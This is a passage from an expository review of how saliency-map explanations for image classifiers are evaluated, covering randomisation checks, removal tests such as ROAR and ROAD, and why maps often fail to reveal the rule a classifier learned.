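Binder and colleagues then compared the randomisation test with a removal test, in which they blurred the most highly rated regions of 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the removal test, even though guided backpropagation does much worse than those two methods under randomisation. They concluded that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but that researchers shouldn't use the amount of change to rank methods.

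Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the speckle. The other avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It measures a map's entropy, which is high if the attributions are spread over many different values, before and after randomising the whole network:

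score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. With this version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. The maps from every method Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all the methods would pass a yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below the random maps included as a check.

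The original idea still holds despite these criticisms. If a method gives the same map after every weight in the network has been replaced, the map can't support a rule about what the network learned. Passing this test is much weaker evidence that a method works, since its maps can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the weights do.

Researchers still run the test on new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied it to SEAMS, a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet images, maps from the trained and fully random networks had a correlation of 0.278. The area selected by both maps was only 4.2% of the area selected by either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) ran a similar test, without SSIM, on convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Plain gradients changed about as much as any method on both kinds of network, but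 the paper warned that sensitivity to the weights does not make a method faithful.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Removal tests change the image and keep the trained model fixed. If a map is right about which pixels matter, removing the brightest ones should lower the class score more than removing others. *RISE* (2018) proposed two widely used versions of the test, along with the masking method of the same name.

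The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. Suppose a photograph has four regions and the probability of "husky" starts at 0.9. Removing the regions in one map's order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If we plot probability against the fraction of regions removed, the areas under the two curves are about 0.28 and 0.55. The first map does better because a lower area means the probability dropped earlier.

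The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. A good map should make the probability rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. The two tests can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do well at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion, where they add useful secondary detail sooner. It recommends deletion because the early steps of that test stay close to the real photograph.

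Both tests have to replace the missing pixels with something. If the software paints them black, the classifier's input is a husky with black squares on it, unlike anything in its training data. The probability may fall because the squares are strange, rather than because the classifier used the pixels they cover. A black patch could also act as evidence for another class.

ROAR, short for Remove And Retrain, deals with the strangeness by retraining, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes:

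1. Draw a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a chosen share of the highest-rated pixels, say 30%, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with other shares, other methods and a random ranking of the pixels.

The new network is trained on images with fixed-value patches, so the patches are not a new kind of input when it is tested. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the method found informative pixels. In the original experiments, several popular methods did about as well as random rankings of pixels.

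Retraining takes a lot of computing time, so *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, instead of ImageNet. It tested eight methods at five removal levels, three times each, for a total of 120 training runs. Integrated Gradients did poorly in these tests despite satisfying completeness.

The harder problem in inferring a rule from ROAR is that it evaluates the original model's maps with a different model. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by snow alone, and a map correctly highlights the snow. A new network trained on images with the snow removed can learn to recognise wolves by their ears and may be just as accurate. If it is, the map gets a bad score even though it was right about the first classifier. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that if several features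 are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

The opposite error is possible too. If a map picks out exactly the pixels of a bird, step 2 leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to identify the class from its shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage. Its alternative, ROAD (Remove And Debias), fills each missing pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours, plus a little noise. To check that this hid the holes, the researchers trained a separate model to find the replaced pixels. The model made many more mistakes with ROAD than with fixed-value filling.

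This filling also made results with and without retraining agree well enough to skip the retraining. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, reports that ROAD avoids 99% of ROAR's computation. It also reports that ROAR can rank methods differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels go first, an inconsistency that ROAD was meant to reduce. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the blurriness of a map still biases its score under both ROAR and ROAD.

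### Replacement pixels in a breast MRI classifier

The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the filling still matters for a recent vision transformer, which classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers ran the deletion test in four ways. In three, they filled the chosen patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value, or the lowest intensity in the scan. In the fourth, they used attention masking, which stops the transformer from using those patches at all, so no filling is needed. This is possible because a transformer can work with any subset of its tokens.

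These are the areas under the deletion curve for three methods and a random ranking, where lower is better:

| Ranking of patches | Dark | Bright | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

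HiResCAM beats chance by almost 0.1 with attention masking but does slightly worse than chance with dark patches, where all four methods are nearly tied. The maps and the classifier are the same in both columns. The researchers suspect that the dark patches looked so unlike real scans that the classifier's confidence fell sharply wherever they were placed.

Attention masking looks like the best choice for this model, but using it doesn't show which map is best. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention weights from all layers, tied at 0.336. Gradient Attention Rollout had the lower area over the first 30% of removals, 0.110 against 0.117, while Grad-CAM did better on insertion. The margins are small and the confidence intervals overlap. The proof by Draelos and Carin covers certain convolutional networks, not transformers, so HiResCAM's poor result here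 doesn't contradict it.

The researchers also averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. This raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random ranking. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage over methods that use only attention may therefore come from being computed for a specific class. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the methods could rank differently for a stronger model.

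### Two methods, one image

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on average removal scores, but their maps looked noticeably different on scans with no lesion. Someone who wanted to know how the classifier recognises a healthy breast might infer a different rule from each method, and the scores would give no reason to prefer either rule.

Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that one is wrong, since they may measure different quantities. Also, if either of two patches is enough for the model's answer, two equally good rankings may put different patches first. Agreement isn't conclusive either. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in the malignant scan that the researchers show, yet their average deletion scores differed substantially.

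### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) produced very different saliency maps by changing images too slightly for a person to notice. These changes can leave the classifier's output almost the same, which seems impossible if the map explains that output.

A formula with one input shows how it can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x)

In the function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x), the second term never changes the output by more than 0.001. But the slope of f is 1 + cos(1000x), which swings between 0 and 2 whenever x moves by about 0.003. A gradient map of this function is accurate at every point but useless for predicting how the function behaves over any larger range. We have to average the slope over such a range to see that the output rises about as fast as x.

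These attacks are designed to find the worst case, but a person who collects maps from several near-identical video frames could still see different apparent reasons for the same answer.

### Training the same network again

Retraining a network can also change its saliency map for the same image. In the 2023 paper *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and in random choices during training, such as the order of the images. All had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

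For each image, Woerl and colleagues calculated the average map μ over the networks and the standard deviation σ at each pixel. They then divided the overall size of one by the other:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

If an image has only two pixels, and one network's map is (1, 0) while another's is (0, 1), the average and the standard deviation are both (0.5, 0.5). Their ratio is therefore 1 at each pixel, even though the two networks rely on entirely different pixels.

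Plain gradients had a ratio of 0.59, SHAP 0.39, Integrated Gradients 0.70 and LIME about 1. Grad-CAM, taken from the last layers, had a ratio of 2.36. For one photograph of a golf ball, the area that a single network's gradient highlighted barely overlapped with the average map.

Grad-CAM was the most stable method, but the ratio may exaggerate its advantage. Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, so its maps can't cancel out when averaged. If each network gave every pixel an unrelated random value between 0 and 1, the ratio would still be about 1.7; with values between −1 and 1, it would be close to 0. However, Woerl and colleagues ranked the methods similarly using SSIM on four images. They also found visible differences between Grad-CAM maps from different networks, despite the coarse grid.

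Unstable maps can still be accurate. Two networks with the same accuracy may have learned different cues, and a faithful method should then give different maps. Woerl and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for SHAP's low ratio. They recommend averaging the maps of many networks. With 30 networks, this raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5. The average map helps a scientist who wants to know which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, but not a hospital that has bought one of the 30 networks, because the average may describe none of them. If the vendor retrains the network next year, a rule drawn from this year's maps may no longer hold.

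### Tests with a known answer

Most of these tests lack an independent record of what the model uses. Researchers can supply one by planting a cue, as Yona and Greenfeld did with pairs of photographs in which only one of the two objects determines the label.

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Each trigger, such as a small patch added to a photograph, made the classifier give an answer the researchers had chosen. They tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger. This was easier than looking for an unknown fault, because a developer would rarely have images that expose the fault, but the methods still often failed to reveal the trigger.

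A planted trigger is a stricter test than a removal curve because the right answer doesn't depend on the choice of replacement pixels. But a classifier might process a small planted patch differently from natural cues such as snow or fur, so a method that works on triggers may not work on those cues.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared the maps of seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists, and used other radiologists' performance on the same task as a benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

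A saliency map can fail to match a radiologist's outline because the classifier used the wrong part of the image or because the map misrepresents what the classifier used. Suppose a classifier detects a collapsed lung by looking for the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and miss the radiologist's outline. An unfaithful map could also highlight the tube when the classifier had used the lung itself, and the overlap score would be the same. Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the classifier was more confident, which suggests that the classifier causes some of the mismatch. However, confident predictions may also come from larger, more obvious abnormalities, which any method would locate more easily.

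## What does a highlighted region leave unsaid?

Suppose a faithful saliency map highlights a husky's ear, meaning that this region did raise the score for "husky". The classifier may have responded to the ear's triangular shape, its grey colour, the texture of its fur or its position at the top of the head. All four can produce the same highlight, but each implies a different rule. If shape matters and colour doesn't, the classifier should still label a husky with dyed ears as a husky.

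Researchers distinguish between "where" the model found a feature, which the highlighted region shows, and "what" that feature is, which it doesn't. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) hypothesizes that attribution methods fail in various situations because people have to guess what kind of feature the model found. Experiments with volunteers have tested how much this missing information matters.

### One region, several properties

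*Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives the example of an iguana photograph that raises the scores of several classes in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. Attribution maps mark the important regions for each class but don't show what in those regions raised each score.

Two classifiers can respond to the same highlighted region in opposite ways. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied classifiers that detect facial attributes, including "pointy nose" and "big nose". When they altered two photographs to lower the "pointy nose" score, the "big nose" score rose. A saliency map that highlighted the nose would be reasonable for either classifier, but it wouldn't show this difference.

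People tend to use their own knowledge to guess what mattered about a highlighted region. A support page from LandingAI, which sells image-inspection software, shows a heatmap that is bright over a knob pointing down instead of right. According to the page, the knob's position had the most effect on the "Abnormal" prediction. That is a sensible guess, but the heatmap marks only the knob, and a scratch or a change of colour could have made the heatmap just as bright there.

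Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, make the same objection about medicine, arguing that a clinician cannot tell from a highlighted region on a chest X-ray which property of that region the model used. For example, a patch beside the heart might contain a cloudy area of lung, the outline of the heart and some grain from the scanner. The clinician would want to act on the cloudy area and ignore the grain.

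*A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* presents Grad-CAM maps for 15 test cases, which were bright over lungs and nodules and dark over text and body contours. The paper concludes that the model's 98% accuracy comes from "medically relevant features rather than spurious correlations". The maps are some evidence that the model doesn't rely on text annotations. But they can't show whether it used a nodule's edge, its density or an artefact of the scanner, since all of these lie in the same place. The paper acknowledges that Grad-CAM can't distinguish benign from malignant nodules, and recommends methods with higher resolution. A sharper map would locate the nodule more exactly, but it still wouldn't show which of these features the model used.

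### Properties with no location

Some properties belong to the whole picture. Take a classifier that scores a grey photograph for "daytime" by its average brightness:

S = (1/N) Σ xᵢ

where N is the number of pixels. Every pixel has the same slope, 1/N, so the gradient map is uniform. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel xᵢ/N, which is a copy of the photograph. If the photograph shows a white husky at dusk, the map is brightest over the husky. Both maps are correct, but the second one would lead most people to think that the classifier had recognised a dog.

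Contrast is hard to recognise from a saliency map. If a model's score is the variance of the pixel values, the gradient for each pixel is 2(xᵢ − average)/N, where xᵢ is the pixel's value and N is the number of pixels. A map of the absolute gradients is therefore brightest over the lightest and darkest things in the picture, such as a white husky and a black tree behind it. Blur and scanner noise are also hard to recognise, because every patch contains a little of the evidence.

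Colour caused a similar problem in *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), which studied models that flag unusual images. In one experiment, red digits and the digit one counted as normal. A blue seven was therefore unusual, and the detector should accept it if it were either recoloured red or reshaped into a one. The heatmaps showed only the second option. They marked the horizontal bar of a seven and the circle of a nine, the parts that a one lacks. A map could have highlighted the whole seven to reflect its colour, but a viewer could not have told this from a map about its shape.

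*Explaining in Style* (2021) gives another example, eye size in a classifier that separates lions from cheetahs. A map can highlight the eyes, but it doesn't show whether their size affected the classification.

### Missing evidence

A score can also depend on something that isn't in the picture. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "healthy" as:

S = 1 − (strongest sign of a lesion anywhere in the scan)

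In a healthy scan, no patch shows any sign of a lesion, so the score is 1. Covering a patch with a blank leaves the score at 1, so the occlusion map is empty, even though the score depended on every patch being clear. This may partly explain why two good methods produced such different maps for breast scans with no lesion.

A map is more useful when the missing feature normally appears in a known place. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* concerns a type of ultrasound that plots movement along one line through the chest over time. A healthy lung slides as the patient breathes, producing a pattern called the seashore sign. When the lung doesn't slide, which can indicate that it has collapsed, the scan shows the stripes of the barcode sign. A heatmap can highlight the stripes, but a clinician has to know what a healthy lung looks like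 in that spot to read them as missing movement.

### Size and direction of the effect

A saliency map also doesn't show how much the score would change without the highlighted region. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) illustrates this with an LRP map of a chihuahua in which the eyes and nose stand out. The viewer can't tell whether the eyes alone are enough for the label, or whether the nose and the outline of the head are also necessary. The map also doesn't show how features work in combination, such as whether the nose would matter if the eyes were missing.

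The paper's alternative is to search for a set of regions whose removal changes the predicted class. Suppose the probability of "chihuahua" starts at 0.9, falls to 0.7 without the eyes, and falls to 0.3 without the eyes and nose, so that "French bulldog" becomes the predicted class. The explanation is then the eyes and nose together. Another classifier could have the same heatmap even if its probability fell only to 0.85 without both, especially after the software rescales the colours.

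Completeness doesn't solve this. In the earlier picture with two patches of snow, Integrated Gradients gave each patch 0.5, but removing either one left the score unchanged.

*Explaining in Style* notes that heatmaps can show which areas to change to affect the output, but not how to change them. It contrasts them with statements such as that the probability of "cat" would fall by 10% "if the pupils were made larger". That statement specifies a property, a direction and an amount, so anyone with an image editor could test it. Some methods try to find such properties automatically.

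### The missing comparison

"Why husky?" can also mean "Why husky and not wolf?" or "Why a dog at all?", and these questions need different maps. Suppose that the muzzle and the blue eyes in a photograph contribute 3 and 2 to the raw score for "husky", and 3 and 0 to the score for "wolf". For "beagle" they contribute 3 and −1, because blue eyes count against a beagle. If husky and beagle are the only dog classes, the maps are:

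| Question | Score to explain | Muzzle | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | husky | 3 | 2 |
| Why husky and not wolf? | husky − wolf | 0 | 2 |
| Why a dog at all? | husky + beagle | 6 | 1 |

The muzzle is the brightest region in the first map, but it has nothing to do with the choice between husky and wolf.

Software can introduce a comparison without the user noticing. If husky and wolf are the only classes with a noticeable probability, and p is the probability of "husky", then the slope of p is:

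∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × (∂S_husky/∂x − ∂S_wolf/∂x)

A gradient map of the husky probability shows, apart from its scale, how each pixel affects the husky score relative to the wolf score. A gradient map of the raw husky score shows each pixel's effect on that score alone, so someone who doesn't know which one the software used can't tell whether the map compares husky with wolf.

In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) combine three attribution maps to highlight regions that are informative about the predicted class but not about a chosen alternative. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that contrastive explanations could particularly suit physicians, because they resemble human reasoning and so make it easier to agree or disagree.

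Elisha and colleagues organised these questions into a taxonomy with two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise (why this class?) or contrastive (why this class and not another?). The granularity is either a single class or a group, such as all cars. They also proposed four metrics, all variants of the deletion test that black out from 10% to 90% of the image:

| Metric | Example question | What it measures after removal |
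|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score | Why sports car and not convertible? | Gap between the two probabilities |
| Class Group Contrastivity | Why sports car and not other cars? | Fall for sports car and average rise for other cars, divided by two |
| Pointwise Group Score | Why car? | Average fall across all car classes |
| Contrastive Group Score | Why car and not truck? | Average fall for cars and average rise for trucks, divided by two |

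For example, if the probability of "sports car" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 at one step and the probabilities of the other cars rise by 0.02 on average, Class Group Contrastivity at that step is (0.5 + 0.02)/2 = 0.26.

Elisha and colleagues tested five methods on two convolutional networks and five on two vision transformers. They count these as ten methods, although Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) appears in both groups. IIA, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of a network, came first on all four metrics for every network and dataset. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, it scored 25.07 on the first metric, against 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for Integrated Gradients. Three of the four researchers had also helped to develop IIA. When it came third on an older contrastive metric, the team took this as a sign that the metric was flawed.

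The methods finished in nearly the same order on all four metrics, so the results give little reason to choose different methods for different questions. Users are likely to mistake an ordinary "Why husky?" map for an answer to "Why not wolf?", but the experiment doesn't measure how badly that works, because Elisha and colleagues adapted each method to the question before scoring it. The metrics also use different formulas, so their scores aren't directly comparable, although Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes.

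### The husky and the flute

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps of one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they explain why the picture might show a flute as well as they explain why it might show a husky. Rudin objects that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class. This can create false confidence in the method and the model, because the maps could be identical for every class even if the model were always wrong.

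Rudin says that maps for different classes would often highlight the same region, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, but she gives one example and no count. The overlap has two possible causes. The method may barely depend on the class, as with the guided backpropagation pictures of a cat and a dog, in which case the map isn't faithful. Or both scores may really depend on the same region, with "husky" perhaps depending on the fur and "flute" on a long, pale shape. Only the second case is a problem for faithful maps.

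Maps for different classes sometimes differ. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) drew Grad-CAM maps for a classifier's first three choices on two photographs of an animal. The legs and the area around them contributed more to the alternative that was a breed of dog. These alternatives were plausible, though, and an unrelated class such as a flute might have given a different result. Drawing a map for a second class takes little effort, and if it matches the first, the highlighted location can't explain why the model preferred one class to the other.

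A well-placed map can still mislead viewers who aren't shown the model's predicted label. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe a map that covers a beagle, leading the viewer to assume the model predicted "beagle" when it might have predicted "grass". In their user study, people more readily accepted maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. Viewers might therefore still accept a map that spilled onto the grass as a map of the beagle.

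### When location is enough

The usual reply to Rudin and Ghassemi is that knowing which region influenced the model is enough if that region should have no influence. If a horse classifier's saliency map highlights a watermark, its developers have found a fault, whichever property of the watermark the classifier used.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a classifier that labelled a brain scan correctly, but the saliency map showed that it had used the eyeball instead of the tumour. Flaws like this led developers to remove eyes and skulls from scans before training. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* reports that a pneumonia classifier often gave large values to features outside the lungs, including the word "PORTABLE" printed on the X-ray. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* notes that patients who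 get portable X-rays are generally sicker, and says saliency maps are better at exposing this sort of mistake than at explaining a model.

A faithful saliency map that is bright over a watermark reveals a problem, but the model may still use other shortcuts when the map is dark there. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correctly classified chest X-rays and saw signs in nine that an artefact had influenced the model, which is a reason to investigate. The other 91 could still include cases where the model used the brightness or grain of a particular scanner, since those properties are present inside the lungs too.

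A highlighted region can have both relevant and irrelevant properties, as a lung nodule or a husky's ear does. The user can't call the highlighted ear a mistake, so they have to guess which of its properties mattered to the model.

Even highlighting the word "PORTABLE", which is enough to reveal a fault in the pneumonia classifier, may not be enough to fix it. The classifier also gave positive weight to the bottom and lower side edges of the X-ray, which may be another sign of a portable scanner. If so, a model retrained with the word erased could use those edges for the same shortcut, which would be harder to notice.

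## Why can the same maps fit several rules?

When one map doesn't show which of several properties the model responded to, more maps help only if the new photographs differ in those properties, and photographs from a single dataset often don't.

### Eight horses and a text tag

The following example is invented, though a real classifier did once recognise horses by a copyright tag. A classifier labels eight photographs "horse". All eight show a horse, and all have the same photographer's tag, a short line of text, in the lower left corner. Every gradient map is bright over the tag and dark elsewhere. Even if the maps are accurate, at least five rules fit them. The model may answer "horse" whenever a photograph contains:

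1. the tag, anywhere
2. any text, anywhere
3. sharp marks in the lower left corner
4. the tag and a horse shape
5. the tag or a horse shape

The first three rules differ in what matters in the corner. Eight maps are no better than one for telling these rules apart, because the corner looks the same every time. The last two rules involve the horse, and the horse being dark in every map doesn't rule them out.

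Suppose two networks each compute an internal score t for the tag and another, h, for a horse shape. One network outputs min(t, h), the smaller score, and the other outputs max(t, h), the larger. Each answers "horse" if its output is above 0.5, so the first needs both features and the second needs only one. Both use the same tag detector, which gives 0.8 if the tag is there and 0 if it isn't. Their horse detectors differ, giving 0.9 for these horses in the first network and 0.75 in the second:

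min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8

max(0.8, 0.75) = 0.8

Both outputs equal t, and this stays true after any tiny change to the image. Every pixel therefore has the same slope in both networks, ∂S/∂x = ∂t/∂x, so the two gradient maps are identical. If someone erases the tag, the first network's output falls to 0 and the second's to 0.75, so only the second still classifies the image as a horse.

Other saliency methods don't reliably solve this. Integrated Gradients gives the tag 0.8 in both networks, provided that t and h are 0 at the baseline and rise in proportion along the path. SHAP gives the tag and horse 0.4 each in the first network, and 0.425 and 0.375 in the second, so the two maps still look alike. Occlusion does distinguish the networks. Covering either the tag or the horse lowers the first network's output by 0.8, while in the second, covering the tag lowers it by 0.05 and covering the horse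 has no effect. But once software rescales the colours, the second network's occlusion map looks just like that of a network that uses only the tag.

Four new photographs distinguish all five rules. The car photograph has the tag in its usual corner, and the horse photograph without a tag has no other text or sharp marks in that corner.

| The model answers "horse" if it finds | Car with the tag | Horse without the tag | Horse, tag at top right | Horse, other text at lower left |
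|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tag | yes | no | yes | no |
| any text | yes | no | yes | yes |
| sharp marks at lower left | yes | no | no | yes |
| the tag and a horse shape | no | no | yes | no |
| the tag or a horse shape | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No two rows are the same, and each photograph is necessary. Without the car photograph, for example, we couldn't tell "the tag" from "the tag and a horse shape". The answers also can't prove the remaining rule, since an unlisted rule, such as "the tag in any corner", may fit them too.

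This test uses only the model's outputs. The maps are useful for identifying the tag as something to vary, but someone who varied only whether the tag was present would not have tested the car. Running such photographs through a real model is also difficult, for example because a tag is hard to erase without leaving a trace.

### Features that occur together

The ambiguity starts in the training data. If every horse photograph there has the tag, and no other photograph has any text or any sharp marks in that corner, all five rules classify the training set perfectly. Training accuracy then doesn't favor any of the five, and a person looking at photographs from the same collection can't tell which one the network learned.

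*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. A team at Oregon State University found that some of the network's heatmaps were bright over a printed character that had nothing to do with the lungs. Grad-CAM's coarse maps had highlighted only the chest area. When the team blurred the chest in an image and left the character intact, the network still classified it as COVID-19.

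For those patients, that result excludes a rule that requires both the character and a diseased lung. It doesn't show whether a diseased lung without the character would also have been enough. Testing that would require erasing the character and keeping the lungs. The team removed the characters from the data, and classifiers trained on the cleaned images generalised much better.

An object's first map can also miss features that accompany it. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) draws several maps for one image and makes each new map avoid the regions already marked. For a photograph of a boat, the maps marked different parts of the boat and its surroundings, with the fifth covering both water and sky. Someone who saw only a map of the hull might infer that the network recognises boats by their shape. But the later maps are weaker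 evidence about what the network normally uses, because they show what can support the label "boat" once the method has excluded the best regions. The water may contribute little when the hull is in view.

### Several sufficient regions in one photograph

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often a classifier has more than one way to recognise the same photograph. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sufficient explanations. Such an explanation is a set N of patches that keeps at least 90% of the class probability when everything else is hidden:

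S(x with only N visible) ≥ 0.9 × S(x)

N must contain no smaller set that passes the same test. There are too many combinations of 49 patches to try them all, so the search kept a short list of the most promising sets and extended them one patch at a time.

For VGG on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, about 80% of photographs had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or about a fifth of the picture. With the widest search, 18% of photographs had two to five sufficient sets with no patch in common, and 31% did if two sets could share one patch. Shitole and colleagues also report averages of about two and five sets per image, which don't fit these percentages. The Oregon State team's later summary gives a figure of about 30%. So a single map is often adequate in this respect, as far as the search could tell, but for a large minority of photographs it leaves out a region that would have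 been enough alone.

The proposed remedy, the structured attention graph, displays up to three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows how the class probability changes as patches disappear one by one. Such a graph would distinguish the two invented horse networks. For the min network, it would start from the only sufficient set, which contains both the tag and the horse. For the max network, it would start from two sets, because the tag alone gives 0.8 and the horse alone gives 0.75, both above the required 0.72.

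In a study with 60 engineering students, the graphs helped. Each student saw ten photographs and judged which of two partly covered versions of each would get the higher score. Students with graphs got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for those with maps from I-GOS, which searches for the most damaging region to hide, and 5.3 for those with maps from Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5 on average. According to the team's later summary, the task used images with multiple explanations, where a single map should do worst. The students also predicted outputs for altered versions of photographs they had already seen explained, so the result doesn't show that they had learned a rule for new photographs.

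Some newer methods are designed to find a single sufficient region. SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the output. For a basket of strawberries, it marks only one or a few, because one is enough. The map correctly shows a sufficient set of pixels, but a viewer who assumes the unmarked strawberries are irrelevant will be wrong about what happens when the marked ones are covered.

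A region that is sufficient for a label when the rest of the image is masked doesn't establish a rule, because an image containing the same pixels may get a different label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows that this can happen within a single photograph. A ResNet-50 labelled the photograph "ladybug" and gave the same label to a small set of its pixels with everything else masked. Adding no more than 20 further pixels from the photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Shitole and colleagues describe their graphs as logical formulas on the assumption that revealing more of an image never hurts the classification, and the ladybug is a counterexample to that assumption.

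Pixels can also count as sufficient when they give the network little confidence in the label. Kelly and Chockler require only that the label stays the same. In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels kept the label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. When they masked a larger set of pixels that was both sufficient and necessary, the network classified the image as "toilet seat".

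### Different strategies for different images

A network may also use different cues to recognise different photographs. The Oregon State team found this when they trained a small add-on network to summarise a bird classifier as a handful of features, each with its own heatmaps. For downy woodpeckers, one feature marked the red patch on the head in males but a different area in females, which don't have the patch. The add-on had merged the two cues into a single "A or B" feature, because this explained the classifier's outputs just as well as two separate features. Someone who had looked only at maps of males could have inferred a rule about red patches that fit every bird they had seen but didn't apply to females.

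*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) uses the search for sufficient sets to compare 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and describes two tendencies. A disjunctive network is confident if it finds any one of several small groups of patches, but its confidence falls quickly when part of that group is removed. A compositional network adds up evidence from many patches, so its confidence falls gradually as patches are removed.

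To measure this, they removed patches from each sufficient set and counted the smaller sets that still gave at least half the original confidence. The average was 7,268 per image for Swin-T, a transformer, and 297 for ResNet-50. Much of the gap came from normalisation, the step that rescales signals inside a network. Giving a modified Swin-T the batch normalisation common in convolutional networks reduced its count from 4,276 to 943.

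A viewer can't use these averages to interpret a particular map. Jiang and colleagues warn that any of the networks may use any of the strategies on a specific image, and that the trends appear only across a large dataset.

### Where an explanation stops applying

The coverage of a local explanation is the set of inputs for which it still holds, and a saliency map does not show this set. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a model that rates film reviews. LIME's explanation for "This movie is not bad" gives the word "not" a positive weight. That is accurate for this sentence, but a reader who applied it to a review containing "not good" would predict the wrong rating.

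Their alternative attaches a condition to each explanation. An anchor is a condition A that holds for the input x and almost guarantees the model's answer. The method tests it on random variations z of the input:

precision(A) = probability that the model gives z the same answer as x, if z satisfies A

coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A

The method looks for the condition with the largest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. For the review, the anchor is that "not" and "bad" both appear. If either word is missing, the anchor makes no prediction.

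Suppose the random variations for the horse networks keep the tag half the time and, independently, the horse half the time. In the min network, the condition "the tag is there" has a precision of 0.5, so the anchor has to be "the tag and the horse are there", which has a coverage of 0.25. In the max network, the tag alone has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The horse alone has the same precision and coverage, so either could be the anchor, and a user who sees only one doesn't learn about the other.

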